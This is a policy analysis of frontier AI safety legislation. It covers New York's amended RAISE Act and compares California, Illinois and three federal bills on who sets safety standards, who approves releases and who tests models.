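New York's legislature first passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that didn't depend on what companies promised. It barred a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted in the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, has no such ban. Cooley reports that the final version also drops the requirement for a yearly independent audit.

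The ban required a result, so a company could not have weakened it by writing a vaguer plan. But it would have been a poor pass-fail criterion. It specified a quantity (the risk of critical harm) and a consequence, but no threshold and no method of measurement. Two competent judges could easily have disagreed about whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100 deaths was unreasonable. A court would probably have judged the company's precautions by what similar companies did and what further precautions would have cost. British courts have long applied a similar standard to workplace risks, but they can draw on a history of accidents and precautions that AI lacks.

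The ban would have left developers unsure whether a release was legal until somebody sued. They could reasonably object to that, but the uncertainty might have been useful. A company that feared a lawsuit would have had a reason to estimate its risk, record its reasoning and follow the strictest practice in the industry, since a court might have asked why it hadn't. Under the final text of the RAISE Act, a company has little to fear from the act if it accepts a large risk openly and follows its published plan.

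The maximum penalties also fell, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amended law resembles SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies to prepare a safety plan, review it at least once a year, and prepare procedures for reporting incidents on time.

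New York kept a rulemaking power that California lacks. It will belong to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Depending on how far that power extends, the office might be able to specify how much detail a threshold needs. It could hardly restore the ban, since legislators deliberately removed it.

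Illinois has enacted a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends all three states' approach by arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a weak argument against the ban that New York dropped, because the ban prescribed no test.

### Who would set the standard under the federal bills

Congress has three serious proposals before it, none of which has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them on 4 December. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ most in whether a company needs permission and whether the government sets a standard:

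| Proposal | Before release | Who sets the safety standard | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | The company needs approval | The government, at least through its approvals | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | The model must meet the standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | The government | Government evaluators inside the company |
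| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan), revised | The government can block a dangerous model | Nobody at federal level has to set a binding one | Independent verification organizations |

The MONITOR Act would create the simplest breach of any law discussed here, which is releasing a model without approval. It would also reverse the burden of proof. In California, the Attorney General has to show that a company broke its promise, so a vague plan helps the company. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would have to persuade the regulator before release, and a plan that never says what "adequate" means would make that harder.

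However, requiring approval doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. The government already approves some releases informally. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release. Hashim and colleagues consider the MONITOR Act effectively a formal version of this practice. If officials can approve a model without stating a criterion, the public won't know what would have led them to refuse it, and companies will have no limit to aim for while training the next model.

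The revised FRONTIER Act is closest to the state laws. Even its July version, which Obernolte introduced (*The Frontier Act*), would have given the government some power to intervene. According to *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, the new office's tasks would include licensing the verification organizations and advising on emergency orders to suspend or restrict training and deployment. But without a binding federal standard, an independent verifier may have little to measure a company against except the company's own plan. The verifier could establish whether the company kept its promises, which would remedy ARI's main complaint about SB 53, but not whether the promises were strict enough.

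The SAFE AI Act goes furthest toward an outside standard. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Models would have to meet government standards before a company released them or used them internally. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the aim is that safety "never depends on a company's promise" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). ARI had observed earlier, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This bill would require that, provided the standards define "adequate".

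One part of the draft still relies on companies to write their own limits. CAISI, the government's AI testing center, could require a developer to "specify" and "adhere to" bounds on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. Developers have an incentive to choose loose bounds, so the effect of this requirement would depend on whether CAISI can reject them. The bounds would at least cover something people can measure before a disaster.

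The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability doesn't require anyone to agree on a threshold in advance, and it gives a company a financial reason to reduce even the risks its plan doesn't cover. But it works poorly for the largest catastrophes, because no developer could pay the damages for a million deaths.

Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about three months of each other, so tests designed for today's models could be obsolete before they became compulsory. Congress could keep the standard from becoming obsolete too by writing the maximum acceptable risk into the law and letting the regulator update the tests.
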